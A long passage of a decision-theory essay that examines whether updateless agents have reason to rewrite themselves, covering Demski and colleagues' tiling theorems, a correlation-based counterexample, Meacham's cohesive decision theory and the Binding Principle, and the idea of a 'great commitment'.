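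If one rejects the line altogether, one can still use the argument to predict which successor an agent would choose, given its beliefs, its way of evaluating rewrites, and the environment it expects. The same calculation predicts that one agent will become an alphabetizer and another will become one that pays Omega, but it doesn't imply that either successor decides well. In 2010, Yudkowsky said he had shown that a causal agent that cares only about results, and expects others to respond to its dispositions, would want a different decision procedure. He said he had not shown CDT to be irrational, and he left readers to judge what his result implied about rationality.

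Schwarz can accept much of the prediction. He agrees that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime should consider which problems the agent would face because of its decision rule. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better in a world like ours if they followed functional decision theory. But Schwarz thinks that someone who faces ruin unless he pays a blackmailer one dollar, and who knows that nothing similar will ever happen to him again, should obviously pay. He adds that neither he nor his opponents can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

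## Proofs that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, and a disputed assumption

The converse of the argument for updatelessness showed that an agent with nothing to gain from rewriting itself already acts on the policy it thinks best. It left open whether an agent running UDT, which works out afresh what to do after each observation, ever has something to gain from a rewrite. When Demski wrote *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* in 2024, he knew of no theorem proving that it never does, and called the claim a conjecture.

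In March 2025, Demski and colleagues published several such theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They knew of no earlier ones for UDT, and they describe their own as mathematical sketches. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them has no motive to change them, so that they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. An agent trusts its later self if it would leave that self unchanged even when it could change it. They would like to apply such theorems to people deciding whether to trust an AI, but think the theorems are a long way from offering much practical advice.

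Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had studied tiling in 2013 for agents that must prove that their actions meet some criterion, and found that Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Under this theorem, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. An agent that relies on such a system can't establish in general that whatever its successor proves will be true, so it has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that agents reasoning with probabilities don't face this obstacle, but he didn't prove that they tile.

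### Rewrites as changes to a table

A policy is like a table with a row for each observation. Each row, which Demski and colleagues call a *policy-point*, pairs an observation with the action the agent takes after it. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they overwrite other rows. Each of these has a counterpart that looks the same to outsiders but leaves the table unchanged. Their example is a robot that could modify its circuits with a soldering iron or just pretend to.

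Suppose the robot will play Omega's game tomorrow, with $10 to pay on heads and $100 to win on tails. Tonight it can solder in an instruction to pay on heads, pretend to do so, or do nothing. If its policy is "solder tonight, refuse on heads", it will in fact pay, because the soldering overwrites the policy's response to heads. We can describe what the robot will do by replacing "solder" with "pretend to solder" and "refuse" with "pay". If any self-modifying actions are left, we repeat the procedure until there are none. The result is the *effective policy*, written eff(π) for a policy π. Here it is "pretend to solder tonight, pay on heads".

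This works only if the procedure always ends and gives the same answer. Demski and colleagues therefore exclude problems in which two rewrites keep undoing each other, or in which the result depends on the order of the replacements. They also assume that a rewrite never fails and that what it changes can't depend on the current policy.

With this notation, the two versions of UDT are

UDT 1.0: π\*(*o*) = argmax*ₐ* E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

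UDT 1.1: π\* = argmax*_π* E(*u* | π\* = π)

Here π\* is the agent's name for its own policy, and "argmax" means the action *a* or policy π that maximizes the expression after it. Both expectations E use the prior, without conditioning on the observation *o*.

Both formulas use ordinary conditional probability, as EDT does, and the paper avoids causal notions on purpose. The theorems therefore don't cover the updateless version of CDT.

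UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can disagree when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent considers one press at a time. If it believes that its other press is red with probability *r*, regardless of what it presses now, green is worth 10(1 − *r*) dollars and red is worth 5*r*, so it presses red if *r* is above two-thirds. If the two occasions looked identical to the agent, a single choice would determine both presses, and a UDT 1.0 agent would press green as well.

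### The proof for whole policies

Like the argument for updatelessness, these theorems assume fairness. Demski and colleagues start with a version called *Policy Fairness*, the assumption that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

If a policy π includes a rewrite, its effective policy, eff(π), does not. Because eff(π) includes no rewrite, it is its own effective policy. So π and eff(π) have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. For every policy with a rewrite, there is an equally good one without, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the robot's case, "solder tonight, refuse on heads" and "pretend tonight, pay on heads" are both worth $45.

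The theorem rules out only a strict gain from soldering. The robot has no reason to solder, but it also has no reason not to, and it might do so if it breaks ties at random. The theorem therefore shows that UDT 1.1 is reflectively consistent, but not that it is reflectively stable. Even if the robot rewrote itself, it would still act on one of the policies that are best by its prior. The model doesn't include the machinery that chooses the policy, so if the robot replaced its whole program with a printed list of the same responses, no row would change and the robot would count as unmodified under the theorem.

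The proof also works for any prior that satisfies Policy Fairness, including a foolish one. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and reward agents whose policies agree with it. Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be in Lizard World or on Earth. It believes that the lizards will pay it $200 if its policy is to refuse Omega, and that it will meet Omega if it is on Earth. Refusing then has an expected value of $100, and paying has an expected value of $22.50. The agent therefore refuses Omega even after learning that it is on Earth, where there are no lizards. Policy Fairness allows rewards that depend on an agent's policy, so Theorem 1 still applies and the agent has no reason to change its policy.

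Demski argued that agents need broad priors to learn, and that broad priors contain many such worlds. He expected an agent with a broad prior to rewrite itself "out of ignorance", since it too could see that it had a problem with learning. Theorem 1 rules this out for an agent that can compare every policy in full. An agent with limited computing power could still rewrite itself, because it may trust the beliefs it would reach with more computation over its current ones.

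Demski and colleagues don't find their theorem very satisfying. UDT 1.1 fills in the whole table in one calculation, so the agent never makes one decision while trusting or distrusting another. They think nobody could build a powerful agent this way, because a real agent has to do new work when it meets a new situation. They want a result that respects what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the *Vingean Principle*, which is that an agent should be able to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. The agent has to rely on more general knowledge, such as how the successor makes decisions.

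### One decision at a time

UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, since it chooses one action while uncertain about the others. But it can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose that on the first press the agent has the extra option of pressing green and rewriting itself to press green the second time too. This is worth $10. Pressing green without the rewrite is worth 10(1 − *r*), so the agent strictly prefers the rewrite if there is any chance that it would otherwise press red the second time.

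To exclude such cases, Theorem 2 adds the assumption of *Policy Coordination*. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each action it prescribes, considered alone, must be at least as good as what the agent actually does after the same observation. To prove the theorem, suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a rewrite after some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective policy prescribes after that observation is then at least as good as the rewrite. That action isn't itself a rewrite, because effective policies contain none, so the agent can't have strictly preferred to rewrite itself.

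This assumption already contains most of what one would like to prove. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable", because the agent trusts itself only because it assumes that its decisions are good. The proof does not depend on how UDT 1.0 reaches its decisions.

Theorem 3 is their attempt to do better, and it needs five assumptions.

- *Limited Self-Modification*: a rewrite changes exactly one row, which can't be its own, and the action it puts there isn't another rewrite.
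- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: rewriting a row has the same expected utility as performing the look-alike when that row already contains the new action.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: consider the best pair of actions, one for now and one for a later observation. If the agent takes the best action now, and knows only that it will later do "whatever belongs to the best pair", it expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
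- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the later action that is best when considered alone is also the one that belongs to the best pair.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will do whatever UDT 1.0 selects, though it may not know what that will be.

The last three depend on the difference between naming an action ("pay") and describing it ("whatever comes out best"). An agent can be sure that its later choice will fit a description before it can name the action.

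The proof uses a chain of comparisons to assess the value of a rewrite. Suppose the agent could now rewrite how it would respond to some later observation.

1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, the rewrite is worth exactly as much as the look-alike together with the new response. Limited Self-Modification ensures that there is only one such response to consider.
2. The look-alike and the new response are one pair of actions among many, so they are worth no more than the best pair that involves no rewrite now.
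3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the best pair is worth no more than taking the best action now and later doing whatever belongs to the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, "whatever belongs to the best pair" is the same as "whatever is best when considered alone", which is what UDT 1.0 selects.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent was already certain that it would do what UDT 1.0 selects. Supposing that it will do so adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best action now that isn't a rewrite.

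The rewrite is therefore worth no more than some action that leaves the agent as it is. For the robot, every step of the chain has a value of $45. Soldering is worth $45, and so is pretending to solder and then paying. A robot running UDT 1.0 will pay on heads anyway, so it has no reason to solder.

For an updating robot, the reasoning fails after the third step. Paying is still part of the best pair, but the robot knows that it will refuse to pay once it has seen heads. Going to bed is then worth nothing, so the robot rewrites itself instead.

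In the button problem, the five assumptions together require the agent to be certain that if it presses green now, it will also press green the other time. An agent with any doubt about this would gain from the rewrite. An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues give in an appendix, doesn't cover this problem. It assumes that learning one of the agent's actions never changes which of its other actions is best, but in the button problem, an agent that has pressed red once should press red again. That version does give a slightly stronger conclusion, that a rewrite is never worth more than its own look-alike.

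### What the third theorem asks of the agent

Theorem 3 respects the Vingean Principle to the extent that the agent doesn't need to know what it will do later. The agent trusts its later choice because it knows how it will make that choice. But Demski and colleagues name two weaknesses.

The proof relies heavily on the agent's ability to reason about itself. Action Coordination, for example, concerns the probability the agent gives to a statement about its own expectations, so the agent has to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. In 2013, Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework that allows this without contradiction. Using it would improve the theorem, but no real computer could carry out the reasoning it requires.

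The other weakness is Faith in Joint Argmax. It requires the agent to know how good its later choice will be, or to overestimate it, before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. Suppose a chess program would give a certain sacrifice a 90% chance of winning if it considered that move, but expects only a 70% chance from "whatever move I find best". The assumption then fails, and a rewrite that fixed the sacrifice in advance could look better to the program than leaving the choice for later. A sensible program would presumably raise the 70% estimate once it noticed the sacrifice, but the theorem requires the estimate to be high enough from the start, which Demski and colleagues consider almost a violation of the Vingean Principle.

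They also call the limits on rewriting severe. The argument for updatelessness is about an agent that can replace its entire decision procedure, but Theorem 3 covers only changes to a single row. They think it should be possible to relax these limits considerably, though not entirely for agents that learn from experience. Such an agent can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never sees all the consequences.

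All three theorems concern agents with unlimited computing power, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture that something similar holds for limited ones. Work on better theorems has continued. Demski (2025) recalls in *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* that after he gave a talk on his latest results, Garrabrant became excited about improving them by letting instances of UDT communicate. Demski thought some proof along these lines ought to work, but he didn't seriously try to work it out for some time.

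### A rewrite and a later choice can be evidence of different things

Fine-Grained Fairness may fail for an agent that uses conditional probability, though it seems the most innocuous of the five assumptions. Such an agent also cares what its choices are evidence of. If a robot solders in an instruction tonight to pay on heads, that choice may be evidence of different things than deciding to pay tomorrow, even though the robot pays on heads either way.

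Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose an agent to act for them. Each agent can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice follows EDT and can choose between two agents. One always keeps its dollar. The other is updateless, and uses Alice's prior to pick the action with the higher expected utility conditional on its taking that action. Bob has the same options, and Alice thinks he is equally likely to choose either. Under her prior, the two updateless agents would almost certainly act alike, but her own choice is no evidence about what Bob or his agent will do. Neither side will observe or predict anything about the other.

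If Alice sends the updateless agent, it will pay. It values paying at −1 + 0.5 × 10 = $4 and keeping its dollar at nothing, because if it kept its dollar, Bob's updateless agent would too. But Alice expects $5 on average from Bob's side whichever agent she sends. The updateless agent would spend a dollar of this, so she sends the one that keeps its dollar.

Alice updates, so this alone is no objection to the theorems. But in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader argued that an agent that is already updateless faces the same difficulty. Under the agent's prior, its decision tomorrow may be correlated with facts that its decision today is not. The agent then has a reason today to stop itself from acting on those correlations tomorrow. The reader concluded that the conjecture about UDT's stability was probably false.

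An example with a single updateless agent shows what goes wrong. Next year the agent will be able to pay $1 to send a stranger $10, and the stranger will be able to do the same for the agent. Neither will see or predict what the other does. Both will decide by the same long calculation, so the agent's choice is good evidence about the stranger's. Under the agent's prior, the stranger has a 90% chance of sending the money if the agent chooses to send, and a 10% chance if the agent chooses to keep its dollar. The expected value of sending is therefore 0.9 × $10 − $1 = $8, and the expected value of keeping the dollar is 0.1 × $10 = $1. The agent is almost certain that it will send.

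This year, however, the agent can rewrite itself to keep the dollar. The stranger can't do this and doesn't know that the agent can. The agent's decision to rewrite itself is therefore no evidence about the stranger, and the agent still expects the long calculation to favour sending.

| What the agent does | Chance that the stranger sends | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves itself alone, then chooses to send | 90% | $8 |
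| Pretends to rewrite itself, then chooses to keep | 10% | $1 |
| Rewrites itself so that it will keep | 90% | $9 |

The agent gains $1 by rewriting itself, even though it follows UDT. Fine-Grained Fairness fails because it requires the last two rows of the table to have the same value, but the other four assumptions of Theorem 3 can all hold. If the agent's prior assigns the table's values to whole policies, Policy Fairness fails too, and UDT 1.1 would choose the policy "rewrite now, otherwise send", worth $9, over every policy that contains no rewrite.

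The example doesn't depend on an exact 90%. Suppose the rewrite is weak evidence about the stranger, and the chance that he sends falls to *q*. The rewrite is then worth 10*q* dollars, which is more than $8 if *q* is above 80%.

The problem in this example is fair in the ordinary sense, because the money depends only on who sends and who keeps, not on how anyone thinks. Policy Fairness and Fine-Grained Fairness are stronger conditions. They concern what the agent expects, which depends on what its choices are evidence of, so an agent could violate both even in a world where nobody cares how it thinks.

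The agent isn't making a mistake, either, any more than the programmer who altered only one of two copied agents.

The mismatch can also make an agent more generous than its later self would be. The reader asked whether a person's decision about how to program an AI could have the same correlations as a decision the AI makes a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter. The reader would expect the person's decision to be correlated mostly with those of other people and other evolved species, and the AI's with those of other superintelligences. Suppose a programmer's choice is evidence about what another programmer does, but her AI's later choice isn't evidence about any other choice. Each programmer's AI will be able to pay $1 to send the other programmer's side $10. If she programs her AI to send the money, there is a 90% chance that the other programmer has done the same.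 If she doesn't, the chance is 10%, and her AI will keep its dollar. Her expected gain is then $1, compared with $8 after subtracting the dollar sent if she makes her AI send, so she shouldn't leave the choice to the AI.

### When, not whether

Demski replied that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so it is "a question of when something tiles, not whether". Given a counterexample, he would ask which assumption excludes it and how much is lost by making it. Here it would be enough to assume that a later action has the same correlations as an earlier rewrite that forces it, which Fine-Grained Fairness ensures. The reader agreed that this would probably rule out the counterexample, but thought it was a big assumption and wouldn't want to rely on it in practice.

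Demski agreed that the assumption was big, but he had expected to need one of that kind. He thought an early rewrite and a later decision with the same result differ only in what Yudkowsky calls the "ritual of cognition", so the counterexample does little harm to the spirit of UDT. He treated such theorems as sanity checks, which show that a decision theory behaves well in easy cases. In other cases, he would count it as a success if UDT at least chose its successor reasonably. He found it quite plausible that UDT needs to be generalized, but he expected even his generalization to need an assumption that excludes this counterexample.

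The reply is right about the theorems, which show only what follows from their assumptions. Calling the difference a ritual of cognition is less convincing, because Yudkowsky's restriction concerns which problems to consider, whereas the correlations are part of what the agent believes about the world. If the agent has good evidence that its later self will reason like the stranger and that its present self doesn't, it can satisfy Fine-Grained Fairness only by ignoring that evidence. By Demski's own standard, UDT chooses its successor reasonably in the example, since the rewrite gains a dollar. But the rewrite gives the agent's later self a response that UDT would not have chosen.

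How much this matters depends on why the agent's choices correlate with anything. In Omega's game, the correlation comes from a forecast of what the agent will do. A perfect predictor foresees payment whether the agent solders in the instruction or decides to pay when the time comes, so both are worth $45 and Fine-Grained Fairness holds. The same is true of Newcomb's problem if Omega's forecast accounts for any rewrite. Finnveden sets prediction aside for this reason, and notes that the updateless agent would be a much better choice if Alice and Bob's agents could see what the other side had sent. The counterexample needs two parties that act alike only because they reason alike. It is most plausible when a long time passes, or much changes, between the rewrite and the act.

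It also affects what one can say about the successor. Finnveden expects an EDT agent to want a successor that helps those whose choices were correlated with the *parent's*, regardless of the successor's own correlations, and that even gathers evidence about who they were. He concludes that this successor, son-of-EDT, is not an updateless version of EDT on the most natural reading of that phrase, because an updateless EDT agent would consider what its own later choices indicate.

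This agrees with the formula for an EDT agent's successor, which conditions its probabilities on the policy that the parent chooses for the successor. When the agent that can send a stranger $10 rewrites itself, its successor is still updateless in that it follows the policy its parent thought best. But if the successor applied the UDT 1.0 formula to its choice next year, using the same prior, it would send the money that its parent made it keep.

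## Acting on a commitment the agent never had the chance to make

An agent that already follows UDT pays Omega whenever its prior favours paying, whether or not it has thought about rewriting itself. Suppose a different agent, which has updated on everything it has seen, gains access to its own code just after Omega's coin has landed heads and Omega is asking for $10. The day before, a policy of paying was worth $45 to this agent, and it would have bound itself to pay if it could. Should it pay now that it can bind itself but already knows how the coin landed?

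### Two stable agents

Suppose the agent expects Omega to come back for ten more tosses on the same terms, making a separate forecast for each toss. The agent's best policy by its present beliefs is to refuse this once and to pay whenever it loses a later toss. An agent with this policy is a *latecomer*. A *payer* has seen the same coin land heads but still ranks policies by the beliefs it had before the toss. The table gives the value of each policy by both sets of beliefs.

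| Policy | By beliefs after seeing heads | By beliefs from before the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay now and later | $440 | $495 |
| Refuse now, pay later | $450 | $450 |
| Refuse now and later | $0 | $0 |

Each agent ranks its own policy first. The latecomer would decline a free rewrite that turned it into the payer, because the change would cost it $10. The payer would decline the opposite rewrite, because by its standard the change would cost $45. They agree on every fact, including how the coin landed, and differ only in the probabilities they use to compare policies.

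The payer and the latecomer are both stable, so we can't use stability to decide which of them is right. Stability does count against an agent that keeps updating and would refuse Omega every time, because by its present beliefs that agent could gain $450 by becoming the latecomer. An updating agent ranks successors by its present beliefs, so it will become the latecomer rather than the payer unless something else changes its view of how to choose.

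(If Omega based its later forecasts on how the agent responds to this toss, the latecomer might hand over the $10 to protect its later prizes. That would be an ordinary investment, which an updating agent could make too.)

### Bad luck or a bad rule

A defender of the latecomer can say that it has done nothing wrong. It had no earlier chance to bind itself, and when Omega asked, it kept money it could only have lost. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, take this attitude to agents that can't bind themselves, although their cases involve no predictors. In one case, Donald has just arrived in Purgatory, and God offers him two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening, before he has had his reward, God offers him two more days in Heaven for one more day in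 Hell, and does the same every evening after that. Each deal is better than stopping, so Donald accepts them all and spends eternity in Hell. If he could have bound himself to stop after a hundred deals, he would have spent a hundred days in Hell and then two hundred in Heaven.

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of Donald's choices was rational but the pattern was not. They argue that people face particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about whole sequences could not influence any of those decisions. If every choice someone makes is rational, she is "beyond rational reproach" as far as decision theory is concerned. In a passage that Meacham quotes, they say that being unable to bind oneself is not a deficiency, and that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind".

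Meacham turns this into a general rule, the *Binding Principle*. If a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents that cannot bind themselves, that result does not count against the theory. He then shows that the principle has awkward consequences for anyone who uses it to defend CDT.

When causal theorists are criticized for ending up poor, they often point to cases where EDT agents end up poor too. One is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Another, due to Arntzenius, is a series of ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose the bet. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than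 losing $2. It expects to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees, and expects to gain $7.

An EDT agent that could bind itself in advance would do well in both cases. It would commit to one box before looking, and to backing the Yankees before hearing the prediction. The Binding Principle therefore excuses its losses when it can't bind itself. But suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent can't cause a different prediction even if it can bind itself from birth, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. The principle doesn't excuse that result. Since it does excuse EDT's losses in the other two cases, the causal theorist can no longer use those cases, which seemed to show that EDT was no better off than CDT.

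Meacham rejects the Binding Principle anyway. In one of his examples, a man knows that Death has an appointment with him in Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city by predicting where he would go. The man is in the desert, an hour's walk from each city, and has five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. As he walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so he follows CDT and turns round. The same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He spends four hours walking back and forth, tired and thirsty, before the threat of the jackals forces him to head for the nearer city. If he could have bound himself, he would have walked straight to one of the cities.

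According to the Binding Principle, those four hours are no objection to CDT. Meacham thinks this reply addresses a different problem, because a man who can bind himself has more options. Good advice for him doesn't excuse bad advice for a man who can't. Omniscience would be useful too, but a decision theory still has to advise people who lack it. Meacham accepts only a weaker principle, that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. That principle doesn't help CDT here, because a theory could recommend doing what the agent would have bound itself to do.

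This is a good objection when an agent ends up badly off by its own standards. At any point in the story, Donald would prefer a hundred deals to an eternity in Hell, and the man in the desert would prefer a direct walk. The latecomer, however, keeps its $10, while an agent that pays after seeing the same coin land heads loses it. Refusing is a loss only by beliefs that still give tails a chance. One can therefore reject the Binding Principle and still refuse to pay Omega. The case for refusing needs a different premise, that an agent should judge its options by the beliefs it has when it chooses. This premise is hard to give up, but anyone who thinks the latecomer should pay has to reject it.

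### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham shows that a theory can avoid these results without binding by constructing one, which he calls *cohesive decision theory*. A *comprehensive strategy* gives an act for every decision problem the agent might face, where a decision problem consists of the agent's beliefs and utilities at the time and the options open to it. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy *s* is

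CoEU(*s*) = Σ ic(*w* : *s*) · iu(*w*),

where ic stands for the agent's initial probabilities and iu for its initial utilities. As in his formula for acts, the colon can have a causal or an evidential reading. The agent finds the best strategy by this measure and performs the act that the strategy prescribes for its present situation. If its initial beliefs made Omega's coin fair and gave it no reason to expect a No-mega, it pays on heads.

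Schwarz puts this theory in the same family as functional decision theory. He says one might arrive at such theories by first thinking that we should turn ourselves into agents that blindly choose as successful agents would. One can then say instead that an agent should deliberately choose the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose. Dai's UDT also makes the agent follow a policy it never adopted in advance.

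The philosophers Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued in different ways that it can be rational to carry out a plan even when abandoning it would now be better. But their theories start from a plan or commitment that the agent has made, and an agent that had no chance to commit never planned for Omega. Meacham stresses that cohesive decision theory requires no plan, foresight or willpower. It is a rule for choosing acts, so an agent can follow it for the first time after the coin has landed.

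People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial beliefs instead of its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by current beliefs, the question assumes that the standard theory is right. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent that follows the theory is already being reasonable. He thinks we should accept such a theory to the extent that its prescriptions are intuitively correct. This is a fair reply, but it gives the theory little support in the case of Omega's coin, where intuitions conflict. By the same reasoning, a payer can't show that the latecomer is irrational by pointing out that the latecomer's choice looks bad from before the toss, because that assumes that the earlier standpoint has authority over the later one.

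Meacham has a second version for those who think a theory should depend only on what the agent believes and values now. It uses the agent's current utilities, and it uses the agent's current beliefs only to weigh what its initial beliefs might have been. Suppose the agent has forgotten its initial beliefs. It now thinks there is an 80% chance that it started out thinking heads and tails were equally likely, and a 20% chance that it knew from the start that this coin would land heads. Paying is worth $45 in the first case and −$10 in the second, so the weighted average is $34 and the agent pays.

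Another argument for paying Omega starts from the cost of commitment devices. Before the toss, an agent might pay a lawyer to draw up a contract that penalizes it for refusing to pay. Being an agent that pays without a contract would save the lawyer's fee, and would also work when no lawyer was available. That is a good reason to become such an agent before the toss, but it doesn't give an agent that has already seen heads a reason to become one.

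Some logical decision theorists offer a more direct argument about Parfit's hitchhiker. If the driver is infallible, nobody who would refuse to pay ever reaches the city. They conclude that the hitchhiker at the cash machine isn't giving up a sure $1,000 by paying, because "in the city and not paying" was never a possible outcome. If he imagines refusing, he should imagine himself dead in the desert. Critics reply that his location plainly doesn't depend on what he does now. But even if the argument works for the hitchhiker, it doesn't apply to Omega's coin. On heads, Omega asks everyone for the $10, whether they would pay or not. An agent can see heads and refuse without contradicting the description of the game, even if the predictor is perfect. To recommend paying, one also has to give weight to a branch the agent knows it isn't in.

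### How far back to go

Any theory on which the latecomer should pay must specify which earlier beliefs it should use. Meacham considers taking "initial" literally, so that the agent uses the first beliefs it ever had, but he finds this arbitrary. An agent that follows this rule can also refuse to pay. Suppose engineers finish designing an agent on Monday, and Omega tosses its coin on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the engineers load a database that includes the result and switch the agent on. When Omega asks for its $10 on Thursday, the agent has never given tails any chance, so by its first beliefs, paying is worth −$10.

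Meacham discusses a similar agent in Newcomb's problem. It follows EDT, and its initial beliefs already include what is in the boxes, so it takes both. He doesn't hold it against EDT that the agent ends up poor, because the agent never expected that taking one box would make it rich. Likewise, the agent that the engineers switched on after the toss has never held beliefs that would give it a reason even to wish it had bound itself.

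One could go back further and evaluate the policy by what the engineers believed on Monday, which makes paying worth $45 again. If they knew about Omega and wanted their agent to have the money, they had good reason to build an agent that pays, but that would have been an ordinary commitment, made while they still could. If they didn't build one, the agent needs some reason to judge its own policies by what they believed on Monday.

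Meacham prefers to use *ur-priors*, the probabilities an agent ought to have if it had no evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether these are the same for everyone, and if they aren't, two agents with the same evidence might be required to respond to Omega differently. Going back this far may also remove the reason to pay. An agent with no evidence doesn't know which predictors exist, so it has to take No-mega seriously too. No-mega gives $100 to those who would refuse Omega. Suppose the agent considers itself equally likely to meet Omega or No-mega. The table shows how the advantage of paying depends on what the chosen standpoint includes.

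| What the standpoint includes | Paying minus refusing |
|---|---|
| Neither the predictor's identity nor the toss | −$27.50 |
| The predictor is Omega, but not the toss | +$45 |
| The predictor is Omega, and the coin landed heads | −$10 |

The advice about whether to pay changes twice, first when the agent learns that it is dealing with Omega and again when it learns how the coin landed. An agent that wants to pay must remember the first fact and set aside the second. Neither "forget what you have learned" nor "use your earliest beliefs" describes this standpoint.

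One variant of UDT has a rule that chooses an earlier self for the agent to defer to. When the agent considers how its action bears on another branch, such as the one where the coin landed tails, it uses the beliefs of the latest earlier self that could have committed the agent, had an opinion about what the commitment would achieve, and did not yet know which branch it would be in. A later self already knows that the coin landed heads and sees no point in paying. A still earlier self would have preferred to wait for more information before committing. The agent's counterpart in the tails branch cannot bind it. The agent uses its present beliefs to assess the ordinary effects of its action.

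The agent should weigh its earlier self's judgement but can override it. With a fair coin, the earlier self compares half of the $100 gained on tails with half of whatever the payment costs on heads. If an emergency the earlier self hadn't foreseen makes the $10 worth more than $100 to the agent, it keeps the money.

This rule works well for an agent that could have committed itself yesterday but neglected to. It gives no clear answer for the latecomer, because none of its earlier selves could commit it to anything. Read strictly, the rule gives the latecomer nobody to defer to and so no reason to pay. For the rule to recommend paying, we must add that an earlier self's wishes count even if it had no power to act on them. But then the power to commit no longer explains why one earlier self has more authority than another.

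Requiring that the earlier self had an opinion also causes trouble. In Nesov's original story, the agent never knew Omega's rules without also knowing that it had lost the toss. It never occupied the standpoint from which paying looks best, so somebody has to construct that standpoint by removing the result from the agent's present beliefs. This seems easy for a coin toss, since everyone would set the probability of heads back to one half, but it is harder to say what else should be removed. Someone who has rejected the religion she grew up in would hardly want to return to her childhood beliefs. She would want her childhood self to know what she has since learned about the world, except for the particular facts that would make it refuse to pay. Choosing those facts by looking for the standpoint that gives the desired answer would make the theory circular.

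Some logical decision theorists answer the question by distinguishing a person from the *decision algorithm* the person uses. The person has a lifetime of memories and habits, but the algorithm that settles a simple choice, such as whether to pay, is much smaller and may run in many places. For example, a predictor may be able to tell whether someone will pay without knowing what words they will use as they hand over the money. On this view, the person can't influence anything that happened before they existed, but the algorithm can influence whatever comes after its earliest run, which may be in a predictor's reasoning.

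This gives a definite answer to the version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction comes before the agent's birth. The agent should take one box if the predictor worked through the algorithm that the agent would later use, because that algorithm had already run when she filled the box. If she relied on the agent's star sign instead, the algorithm had not run, and the agent should take both boxes.

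But the distinction doesn't settle what to do after heads. It helps identify what depends on the algorithm's output, including Omega's forecast. That forecast is worth $100 only if the coin landed tails, though, and the agent knows it landed heads. An agent could accept that its algorithm determines the forecast, update on heads, and keep its $10. It needs a separate reason to go on giving tails a weight of one half.

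### A theory of commitment

The dispute might look different if theories such as UDT are about which commitments to make rather than which acts are rational, as Schmied proposes in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Everyone agrees that it can help to bind oneself in advance. Schmied suggests making one general commitment now, the *great commitment*, to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. *Commitment theory* would then cover how we should force our later selves to be irrational, leaving the question of which choices are rational to decision theory.

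The proposal is meant to make functional decision theory easier to accept where its advice sounds worst. In a case Schmied adapts from the philosopher Will MacAskill, you are the last person in the universe and must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box covers your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box is transparent, and you can see a live bomb in it that will burn you to death if you take that box. Omega, now long dead, put the bomb there only if it predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left. Its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

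Functional decision theory tells you to take the bomb. Committing to this beforehand would have given you a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death, while committing to the opposite would have made the cleaning almost certain. The first commitment is better unless burning to death is about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. A commitment theorist can say that taking the bomb is irrational once you can see it, but that it was worth becoming someone who would take it. Schmied thinks people really can bind themselves like this, just as someone who resolves to get up early may do it even if they don't feel like it in the morning. He leaves open whether anyone would keep the commitment after seeing the bomb.

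According to Schmied, the great commitment is good by definition and gives the same advice as functional decision theory. The best reply came from a reader, who argued that the commitment would make you updateless only about what you learn after you make it, because a fully updateless version would look worse by your current decision theory. For example, if the latecomer commits itself to paying from now on, it gains $450 from Omega's next ten tosses. If it extends the commitment to the toss it has just seen, it loses $10 and gains nothing. The great commitment is therefore good by definition only if it is limited to what the agent learns afterwards, and that version produces an agent like the latecomer.

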